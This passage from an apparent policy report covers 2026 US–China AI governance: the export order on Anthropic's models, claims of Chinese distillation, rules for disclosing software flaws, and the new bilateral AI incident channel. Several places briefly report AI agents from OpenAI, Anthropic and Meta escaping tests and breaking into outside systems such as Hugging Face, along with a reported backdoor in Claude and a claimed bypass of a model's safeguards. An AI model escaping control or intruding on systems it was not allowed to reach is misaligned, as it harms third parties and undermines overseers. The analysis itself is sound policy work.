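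The reason for the order is disputed. According to press reports cited by Mayer Brown, a US company had warned officials that researchers could get round Fable 5's safeguards and reach its full attack abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the model identified a few simple, known vulnerabilities, and said other public models could find them too. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

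Anthropic has an interest in this account, and the government has not published evidence against it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes speculation that the administration had singled out a company it was already fighting. A contributor to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the model had not seriously alarmed officials. But hostility to Anthropic can't explain why, within two weeks, the government had also asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, so officials could have had a real fear as well as a grudge.

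The government lifted the controls in stages, and accounts differ on who could then use Mythos 5. The 26 June letter eased the controls only for Mythos 5 users, although the public had been using Fable 5. Commerce Secretary Lutnick then announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn" and named both models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. But MacCarthy and Schonander wrote in mid-July that only approved US users could have Mythos 5.

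| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign national; Anthropic switches the model off for everyone | The same |
| 26 June | No change | Exemption for certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff |
| 1 July | Licence requirement gone | Licence requirement gone |
| Mid-July | Available to the public | Still limited to approved US users, according to MacCarthy and Schonander |

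These accounts are compatible if the remaining limits on Mythos 5 came from an arrangement between Anthropic and the government, not from export law. The order to Anthropic had ended, but the government still helped decide who could use the company's stronger model.

The order was meant to keep a model from China's spies, but it also gave allies a reason to look for suppliers that Washington can't cut off. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, calling the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe, and counts some 46 countries that are putting public money into their own AI projects.

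### Is it a licensing system?

CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published before the action against Anthropic, presented the June order as proof that the administration had little interest in regulating. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, was calling the result a "de facto" licensing system, one that exists in practice without a law behind it. Conner notes that because the framework is secret, outsiders don't know which models it covers, who may read it or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

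Conner had argued at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that several acts together created a licence, though no single one did. After the government had shown with Anthropic that it could take a model off the market, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. A company is unlikely to treat such a request as optional after seeing a competitor lose its main product. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

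Not all the critics oppose the president. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the executive order had really set up an involuntary approval system. Conner, writing for a think tank close to the Democrats, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate but objects to the lack of rules. Without them, an administration could secretly favour a political ally as a "trusted partner" or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. Conner wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

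One argument against calling this licensing is that the president could not lawfully create a permit scheme without Congress or an existing statute. Just Security made this point and predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt. But courts can step in only if a company sues, and a developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next launch may prefer not to. The only compulsory order lasted less than three weeks, which is weak evidence of a licensing system, though its effect on OpenAI suggests that one order may be enough.

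This power works only on companies within Washington's reach and mostly before a release, which is the more important limit in dealing with China. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. A source told Axios that China "doesn't care" about the US government's good graces. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

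### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer never obtains the stronger model's weights. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic and OpenAI restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competitors.

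The White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation in April. In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the company had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to make it. DW (2026) reported that Bessent then threatened to impose financial sanctions on Chinese companies or add them to the Entity List, which cuts foreign companies off from American technology. Moonshot denied the charge and attributed the model's performance to its own design improvements.

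On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and America's civilian cybersecurity agency published a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies wrote that distillation is at the core of these companies' strategies and accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models. They said companies spread millions of requests over many accounts and intermediaries to avoid notice. They judged that China's leaders tacitly encourage the practice but don't direct it.

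Because of the June withdrawal, Fable 5 was publicly available for less than three weeks in total before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had earlier access, it could have used Fable 5's answers only late in Kimi K3's development, which limits how much they could have contributed. This doesn't affect the charge about the other 17 models.

It is also unclear how much attack ability passes from one model to another in this way. In the joint British and American assessment, Kimi K3 scored less than half the average of the best American models. CyberScoop's summary of the advisory mentions coding, reasoning and data analysis, and coding skill is useful to an attacker. The security concern is that a developer can copy some of a closed model's ability without its safeguards and then publish the weights. But much of the dispute is about commercial advantage, and officials have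 a reason to describe a commercial loss as a threat to the nation.

China's government says distillation is normal. In July, Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026) carried a Commerce Ministry statement calling the US sanctions threats "AI hegemony". After the advisory, Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported the ministry's view that Washington was politicising an ordinary technical and commercial matter and seeking a monopoly of computing power. The ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if the US used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies, according to the Associated Press (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the allegations false and attributed the country's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation.

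CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a translation of *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* with a note that the Chinese ministry denied any distillation of American models while arguing that companies in both countries do it widely. The two claims are less convincing together than either would be alone, though they don't strictly contradict each other. The Chinese side has a better point about double standards, because American developers are being sued by authors and publishers who say the companies trained models on their work without permission. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) makes the broader complaint that Washington has made a widely accepted technique grounds for a security accusation.

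Even a government that wanted to stop unauthorised distillation would struggle to detect it. Kyle Chan told the Associated Press that separating it from ordinary requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack" (Michigan Public, 2026). He thought American laboratories could do better by sharing information with one another.

### What China's acts suggest

China's leaders were treating AI as a national security matter well before Mythos. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety, in the national security section of a decision on reform. That September, a national standards committee issued the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists AI-assisted cyberattacks among the technology's risks. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has an article on AI that provides for both research support and closer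 monitoring of risks.

The Chinese rules with the most practical force date from August 2023. They require a company to pass a security assessment before it offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Officials wrote the rules mainly to control content, including anything they consider a threat to the state or to Party rule. The rules say little about a model's ability to attack computer networks, but they give China an established system of review before release, which the United States lacked until this summer.

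*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues that the two governments are converging on AI safety while trusting each other less. Xiao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that Xi Jinping devoted a quarter of a July speech in Shanghai to safety, calling for early warning and emergency response systems and for AI to stay under human control. Around the same time, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor (a hidden way in) in Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Xiao does not say whether anyone outside China confirmed the finding. Xiao also criticizes Beijing for not publishing its own clear agenda for the talks with Washington.

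In *How the US and China Can Step Back*, MacCarthy (2026) describes parallel fears: Washington suspects that people in China could use American models against US infrastructure, and Beijing suspects the reverse. MacCarthy also wrote in July that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users. This would be a large change, because Chinese companies publish nearly all their models, but the only source for it here is MacCarthy's statement, not a published rule. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November is evidence against it. If China has adopted such a rule, either that model falls below its threshold or officials don't yet enforce it.

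Beijing has reasons to hesitate. Open models win foreign users and reduce other countries' dependence on American companies, especially now that Washington has shown it can make a closed model unavailable overnight. They can also help defenders in a crisis. Xiao points out that an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. But anyone who wants to attack a Chinese hospital can use the same models.

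### How each state handles the flaws it learns of

A spy agency that knows of a secret flaw in a foreign ministry's email system can use it to read the ministry's messages. If it tells the software's maker, the maker will fix the flaw and the agency will lose its access. But if the agency keeps quiet, any hospitals and banks in its own country that run the same software will remain vulnerable.

The United States weighs these interests through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new, publicly unknown flaw submits it to an office at the NSA, which informs the other agencies within one working day. Agencies with an interest in the flaw have five working days to agree or object. If they can't agree, a board from ten departments and agencies, including the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the CIA, votes on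 whether to disclose it. The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and how useful it is for intelligence. If the board chooses disclosure, the government aims to tell the product's maker within seven working days. Otherwise, the board reviews the flaw again each year.

The process does not cover flaws that an agency has promised a seller or foreign partner to keep secret, and the public learns little about its results. The NSA said in 2015 that it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through internal review, but that figure doesn't show how serious the other 9% were. According to a later intelligence report, the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that it had reviewed in an earlier year and kept secret at the time. By comparison, Mythos Preview identified thousands of candidate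 flaws in weeks.

WannaCry, an outbreak of malicious software in May 2017, is the standard example of the harm that can result when a government keeps a software flaw secret. Former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA had used a flaw in Windows for more than five years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's exploit. The NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. The group published the exploit in April, so attackers could use the flaw without rediscovering it. The next month, WannaCry used the exploit to disable more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. The US and British governments blamed North Korea.

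Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require a company that sells network products in China to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The rules also forbid people to publish a flaw before a fix exists without consulting the authorities, or to give an undisclosed flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. Independent researchers may report flaws to the ministry but don't have to. In December 2021, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business after the company reported a critical flaw in Log4j, a very widely used program, to the American foundation responsible for the program without promptly telling the ministry.

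In the invented case of the document-sharing program, the maker needed 60 days to produce a patch. If the company sold that program in China, the ministry would know about the flaw for at least 58 of those days. Officials could use the time to protect Chinese networks, which is the stated purpose of the rules, or to break into foreign ones. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), written by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that companies' reports reach bodies connected with the Ministry of State Security. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to greater use of zero-days by Chinese state groups. The increase is suggestive, but it could also come from better hackers or better detection.

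Other governments also require early reporting. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act gives manufacturers only 24 hours to notify authorities, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Participation in the American clearinghouse is voluntary, but like the Chinese rules, it raises the question of whether agencies could use reported flaws for spying. The NSA helps to form the clearinghouse, and companies may bring it unpatched flaws. The June order directs it towards repair but does not forbid agencies to use what they learn there for spying. The framework's secrecy makes it hard for foreign governments or American companies to rule that out.

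If an agency expects others to use AI to find its secret software flaw within months, it has more reason to get the flaw fixed, but also more reason to use it at once. Who uses the software matters at least as much. If American hospitals and Chinese ministries use the same program, both governments put their own country at risk by keeping a flaw in it secret. If only Chinese ministries use it, Washington risks almost nothing by keeping the flaw secret, and Beijing risks as little with programs that only Americans use. As each country replaces the other's software with its own for security, more flaws will affect only one of the two countries, and the other's government will have more reason to keep them secret.

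## What the United States and China have said and agreed

American and Chinese officials have talked about AI a good deal since 2024, but very little of what they said appears in text published by both governments. In this section, "floated" means that officials mentioned an idea to reporters anonymously, and "proposed" means that they put it forward publicly. An agreement counts as confirmed only if both governments describe it, since one may announce an agreement that the other never mentions. In 2026 the two governments confirmed two new agreements, one for a regular dialogue on AI and one for a channel for incidents, neither of which limits what a model may do.

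### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The first official US–China talks devoted to AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold them. Both sides called the discussion constructive but issued no joint statement. The White House said its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. China's foreign ministry said its delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

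Those two complaints largely explain why the talks stalled. Washington wanted to discuss dangerous uses of AI and had said beforehand that its technology restrictions were not up for negotiation, while Beijing regarded the restrictions as the main problem. The delegations were also poorly matched. Technology officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. In August 2024 China said the two governments would hold a second round at a suitable time, but they had not announced one when Biden left office in January 2025.

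The two leaders agreed on slightly more when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, and China's account of the meeting included the same point. The United States, Britain and France had made this commitment in 2022, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. China's agreement was therefore a real change, but it conceded little, since neither government had said it wanted a machine to make that decision.

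The Lima statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the computers that inform that decision. An AI agent that broke into an early-warning network and fed it false data could mislead the people making the decision without anyone breaching the statement.

### May to September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent then spoke of a "protocol" of best practices that would keep the most capable models away from non-state actors. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that on 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, answering a question at a press briefing, said the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments. The spokesperson talked about promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

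Little more became public until 7 September, when Reuters reported that the two governments were preparing for AI talks in the middle of the month. These would be their first official talks devoted exclusively to AI since Trump returned to office. A White House official told Reuters that no AI-related meeting was planned for mid-September. One unnamed source briefed on the discussions raised the idea that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked attacks, but no official publicly adopted it.

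Bessent did meet the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September, but they discussed trade as well as AI, so the White House denial may have been literally true. After the talks, Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, with the aim of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two countries. China's official news agency reported only that the two men had discussed issues "relating to AI", according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026).

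By this point the United States was asking for less. Keeping models from non-state actors would have required both countries to control who could obtain them, which is hard to reconcile with China's practice of publishing model weights. Self-policing would have required competing laboratories to share information about attacks. A notification mechanism requires neither, and it was the only one of the three ideas that China publicly accepted.

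### The announcements of 26 September

The US and Chinese governments published separate lists of results after Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Xinhua published *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

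The American and Chinese texts match so closely on AI that officials must have settled most of the wording together. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American text, under which the new dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The Chinese text contains the same phrase, and both texts commit the governments to "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

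The largest difference is that the White House used "super intelligence", or SI, where China's list has "AI". The White House said the two countries had agreed to use its term. Either the Chinese side never agreed to it, or it agreed and then ignored the term.

Many researchers use "superintelligence" (SI) for a future system that far outperforms people at nearly everything. Under that definition, a channel for "SI incidents" would not cover an attack that uses any existing model. The Trump administration uses the term for AI in general, so the channel presumably does cover such an attack. But a later administration, or a Chinese official looking for a reason not to answer, could read the term more narrowly. The two countries could remove this doubt by defining the term in a shared text.

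A smaller difference concerns timing. The American text said the next exchange would occur "by" November 2026, and the Chinese text said "in" November. Both texts referred to the "next" exchange, which suggests that the two governments counted the September talks as the first.

According to China's list, the two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. China lists the memorandum separately from the AI channel and does not explain how the two would work together. Either might cover a cyberattack by an AI agent on a naval base.

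### Shenzhen and the claims that followed

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to exchange practices for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. According to The Straits Times, he also warned that the countries' interests "will not always coincide". China did not publicly confirm the planned exchange of testing practices in its account of the Shenzhen summit nine days later.

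That meeting lasted about an hour and had to cover tariffs, farm goods, Iran and Taiwan as well as AI. It came just after Washington had tightened its chip restrictions. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, thought farm trade would be easier to advance than AI and chips, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

Trump told the American broadcaster NBC afterwards that the leaders had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but "didn't get into the definition". These quotations come from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) and may not be exact. The article quotes Trump as saying that China has "limitless demand" for farm goods, whereas Ng quotes him as saying "insatiable appetite", so BigGo Finance may have translated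 his remarks back into English.

Even if the quotation is accurate, "minimum guardrails" describes an attitude the two leaders shared rather than a rule they adopted. On the same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States would oppose strong regulation of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for AI to remain under human control. Trump's two remarks are compatible if the guardrails are as limited as a telephone line and a promise to keep people involved.

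Bessent was more specific the next day, telling the business channel CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by SI. Later in the interview, he said the agreement was that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved, AsiaOne reported.

These are different rules. Suppose a military AI agent detects an intruder and, without asking anyone, shuts down the foreign server behind the attack. That would break the first rule, because no person took part in the decision, but it would probably satisfy the second, because few officers would call shutting down one server a major operation. Most military cyber activity is small and frequent, so the understanding would cover much of it only under the first rule.

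Neither version would have stopped the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Intelligence services and their contractors do much hacking, and a rule about military decisions may not apply to them. The people running that campaign also made its main decisions, so they could have truthfully said that humans were involved.

Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting only partly supports Bessent. Xinhua attributes to Xi the view that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It does not mention military AI or guardrails, or say that the two leaders agreed on this view. Elsewhere in the account, Xinhua writes that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so the different wording on AI is probably deliberate.

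Xi's sentence was not new either. He had said almost the same thing in Shanghai in July and, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), at the opening of the September summit. Bessent may have heard this familiar Chinese position and described it as a military agreement, or the leaders may have discussed the military point and China chose not to publish it. China's foreign ministry confirmed the May dialogue only when asked, so its silence is not a denial. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

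It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. Yonhap suggested in September that the exchange was probably the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent said that meeting would advance the dialogue. Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview mentions the dialogue. If the exchange was the leaders' hour-long meeting, experts had little time to compare how they test models.

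The table compares the two governments' wording and gives the status of each item.

| Date | United States | China | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The same point | Confirmed by both |
| May 2026 | A "protocol" to keep models from non-state actors | A dialogue "between the two governments" | Talks confirmed by both; protocol announced by the US only |
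| 7 September | Laboratories should "police themselves" and share information | No public response in Reuters' report | Floated |
| 20 September | A "notification mechanism" | Talks on issues "relating to AI" | Proposed by the US |
| 26 September | An "SI" dialogue, next exchange "by November" | An "AI" dialogue, next exchange "in November" | Confirmed by both |
| 26 September | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" | Confirmed by both |
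| 26 September | Both countries will say "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" | Announced by the US only |
| 10 November | Exchange of "best practices" for testing models before release | Not in the Shenzhen account | Expected by the US |
| 19 November | "Minimum guardrails" | Not in the Shenzhen account | Announced by the US only |
| 20 November | No "major military operation" without a human | AI "always remains under human control" | Military rule announced by the US only |

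### What the channel leaves open

On the day the two governments announced the channel, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Officials have since described the qualifying incidents only in general terms. Bessent spoke in September of incidents that could affect national security and in November of "serious" ones.

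Depending on its definition, a government could count any of the 2026 cases as an AI incident or not. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, both companies were American, so Washington could reasonably have treated the matter as domestic. Beijing might still have wanted to know that an American laboratory had lost control of agents that could attack outsiders. In the French supermarket case, the only suggested link to China was Bessent's claim about the model. The December case involved the discovery of weaknesses in cryptography rather than an attack.

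A low threshold would also affect the two countries unequally. If every unauthorised intrusion by an AI agent during testing counted, the United States would have had at least six to report by the autumn: one by OpenAI's agents, four by Anthropic's and one by Meta's. China might have had none to report, even if its developers had just as many accidents. American officials would have reason to resist a rule that made their side do nearly all the reporting. With a high threshold, such as deaths or the failure of a power grid, the channel might go unused for years, and nobody would know whether it worked.

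Neither government has said who would alert the other. Bessent and He Lifeng, who prepared the September agreement, are economic officials. An alert from the NSA or China's Ministry of State Security would have to reach the other country through a finance official, a diplomat, a military officer or a direct line between intelligence services. The intelligence services would understand the technical details best, but they also have the most to hide and the least reason to believe each other.

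Companies and infrastructure operators would often learn of an incident before any government did. In September, ABC News reported, OpenAI called for infrastructure operators as well as governments to set up secure channels for sharing threats and new vulnerabilities. The announced channel connects only the two governments, so a Chinese bank under attack by an American company's agent would have to tell Beijing, which would tell Washington, which would have to find the right company. Even though both companies in the Hugging Face intrusion were American and willing to cooperate, ten days passed before anyone publicly linked it to OpenAI.

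It is also unclear whether a government may use the channel to ask questions. "Notification" suggests that the responsible side speaks first, but the victim may notice the attack before that side knows it is responsible, as happened at Hugging Face. If Beijing could ask whether an attack came from an American test, the channel would be useful several days earlier than if Beijing had to wait for Washington to work that out. The September texts permit such questions, since they call it a "communication" channel, but they don't oblige either side to answer.

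Testing information is just as poorly defined. "Best practices" could mean a general description of how officials organise a test, the score at which they start to worry, the results for a particular model, or the tasks themselves. The general description is easy to share, but the other side could learn most of it from published research. Results and tasks would be far more useful, but sharing them would reveal what a country's models can do and which attacks its government fears most.

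American officials are also unlikely to give Beijing the NSA's classified benchmark or the framework they have withheld in an American court. China's pre-release reviews deal mainly with political content, so its officials may have less to offer on cyber testing, beyond the methods Shanghai AI Laboratory has published. In the near future, an exchange would probably consist of material that is already public.

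### Do these steps matter?

One reason to take the 2026 agreements seriously is that they went further than the 2024 talks in Geneva, after which each delegation described its own complaints. In 2026 the governments published matching sentences and created two arrangements that officials can build on. George Chen told ABC News that the notification mechanism set a precedent that other countries might follow. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders, as quoted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Working-level contacts are important because officials can respond to an emergency when the leaders can't be reached.

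The accidents of 2026 also show that a channel is needed, and keeping one open would cost very little. If an escaped agent reached a Chinese hospital or an American port, a short message explaining that a test had gone wrong could prevent a retaliatory attack. The message would be useful even if the two governments had little trust in each other, because the recipient could check it against its own records.

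The sceptical case also starts from the fact that neither government gave anything up in September. Both can keep all their models, chip restrictions and the software flaws they have kept secret, and no published text sets a deadline for an alert or a penalty for failing to send one. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

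The governments' actions around the talks support this view. They agreed on the channel in the same month that the United States issued its advisory on distillation and China threatened countermeasures. A week before Shenzhen, Bessent publicly made the claim about the French supermarkets, the kind of allegation a working channel could have handled privately. He may have raised it through the channel first, but neither government has said so.

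The channel also depends on each government's willingness to report embarrassing accidents. A government that reports one admits that its companies lost control of a dangerous system, and it gives its rival an argument for restrictions or sanctions. China has refused American calls on an existing military line during past crises. The United States would have to trust China's security services not to use a warning about a new kind of attack to carry out that attack.

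Slowdowns at two American AI companies give another reason to want more than a telephone line. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in AI development and warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead as a result, according to ABC News. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company was slowing down too. It is hard for one country's laboratories to keep holding back if the other's don't, and nothing the governments have confirmed addresses that problem.

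The sceptics are right that the channel cannot yet have made anyone much safer, because so much about it is undecided. But rival governments have more use for a channel than friendly ones, which would talk anyway, so some critics are wrong to imply that competition between the two countries makes it worthless. The channel's value depends on details that officials could settle without agreeing about chips, distillation or Taiwan. If they have not settled those details after several more meetings, the most likely explanation will be that the announcement was the main purpose.

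Trump and Xi have one more meeting planned this year, at the G20 summit in mid-December at Trump's Doral golf club in Miami. The published expectations for it concern trade. The tariff truce agreed in September runs to 10 January 2027, and the two governments still have to finish tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Bessent said after Shenzhen that he was approaching Miami with "a very realistic point of view", according to AsiaOne. Because the tariff truce has a deadline and the AI channel does not, AI could easily get even less of the leaders' time in Miami than it did in Shenzhen.

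## What earlier agreements show

Washington and Beijing had tried to manage trouble between their computer networks before they announced the incident channel in September 2026. In 2015, they promised to stop one kind of hacking, and they set up a dialogue and a hotline to support the promise. The history of that promise and of other agreements between rivals is the best guide to how the new channel might fare, though there are few cases and none concerned AI.

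### The 2015 promise on commercial theft

In May 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets from companies including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. In April 2015 President Barack Obama authorised sanctions on people and companies involved in such thefts. China sent a delegation led by Meng Jianzhu, a senior Communist Party official, to work out an agreement after news got out that US officials were preparing to impose these sanctions, PBS reported.

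Obama and Xi Jinping announced the result on 25 September. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". If malicious activity came from one country's territory, its government would also respond promptly to the other's requests for help. Ministers would discuss cybercrime twice a year, and the governments would set up a hotline for problems with these requests.

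The promise did not cover spying for national security, which both countries do and neither wanted to give up. Earlier in 2015, the US government discovered that hackers had stolen records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel office. Officials suspected China, but the promise would not have forbidden even a theft of that size. Segal and Laskai note in *A New Old Threat* that the promise also might not cover attacks on defence contractors or on makers of technology with both civilian and military uses.

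This exception made agreement possible, but it also made a breach very hard to prove. Suppose Chinese hackers steal the design of a navigation system from an American company. The theft breaks the promise if they give the design to a Chinese manufacturer to copy, but not if they want it for China's navy. The victim sees the same intrusion either way. The word "knowingly" left a second gap. At their joint news conference, Obama said Xi had told him he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of every one of 1.3 billion people.

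Obama also said the question was now "are words followed by actions?" (*The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China*, 2015). The agreement did not make anyone responsible for checking whether theft had stopped. Ministers were to review how quickly and how well each side responded to requests for help. They met three times before Obama left office and once in a new format in October 2017, and then the dialogue lapsed. Intelligence agencies and private security companies were left to judge compliance.

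### Why the fall in intrusions proves little

The best-known evidence is *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It covers 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that FireEye believed were based in China or served Chinese interests. American organisations owned 182 of the compromised networks. FireEye counted more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016).

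The monthly figures apparently count an intrusion in every month it lasted, because otherwise four months at the April 2014 level would exceed the total for the whole period. Part of the fall could therefore have come from victims removing intruders sooner rather than from fewer new break-ins.

*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report in Fortune, shows that security executives and government advisers concluded that China seemed to be keeping its promise. But FireEye found that the decline in espionage had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. A steady fall of about 10% a month from April 2014 would have reduced the count from 70 to five by May 2016, even if the pace had not changed when the two leaders met.

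During the decline, Xi was also bringing the military's hacking units under central control and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes. Security companies were exposing Chinese groups and their methods, and Washington was bringing charges and threatening sanctions. FireEye attributed the decline to all of these and treated the agreement as one event in a longer change. It also saw a further drop just before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid bad publicity.

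Showing that the agreement caused the fall would require knowing what the groups would have done without it. Comparing the United States with countries that had no such agreement might help, but FireEye described the decline for the United States and 25 other countries combined. The company also saw only what its customers and tools revealed, so a group that became stealthier could look like one that had stopped. Segal and Laskai suggest that China may have been moving the work from the military's hackers, who were relatively easy to detect, to more skilled ones at the Ministry of State Security.

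The agreement's public promise may still have helped by giving Beijing another reason to control its hackers. But the threat of sanctions probably contributed to both the promise and the fall in FireEye's figures, so those figures could look much the same even if the agreement had done nothing.

### The finding that China broke the promise

By late 2018, American officials were saying that China had broken its promise. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said in November that China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. But he also said that the number of attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015 and that the matter was "not black and white", the South China Morning Post reported.

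In December, US prosecutors charged two men with breaking into companies that run other businesses' computer systems and, through them, into clients in at least a dozen countries. They said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Rosenstein said in *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers* that this activity violated the 2015 commitment. In *UK and allies reveal global scale of Chinese cyber campaign*, the UK government blamed the same group and said parts of the Chinese government were not keeping a similar promise to Britain.

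These were accusations by parties to the agreements, and no court has tested the American charges at trial. Some of the alleged hacking took place before September 2015. Still, the targets included mining, packaging and consumer electronics companies, and that breadth is fairly good evidence of a commercial motive.

The wider figures are harder to interpret. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) found continuing Chinese activity "at lower volumes" than before the agreement. Most known operations against private industry targeted defence contractors or suppliers of computer and communications services, which are also natural targets for ordinary spies. The report defined economic espionage as taking a trade secret without permission, whatever the thief's purpose, so a theft could meet this definition without breaking the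 2015 promise. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* objected to press coverage that presented the report as showing a growing threat despite the agreement.

The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* argued that there was fairly limited evidence of intrusions that obviously broke the agreement's terms, and that the word "knowingly" in the agreement may have encouraged China to make its role easier to deny. On this view, the promise changed how China spied more than how much it took. Segal and Laskai offer another explanation for the renewed hacking. Beijing may have felt it had little to gain by keeping its word once the Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment.

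### The United Nations norms

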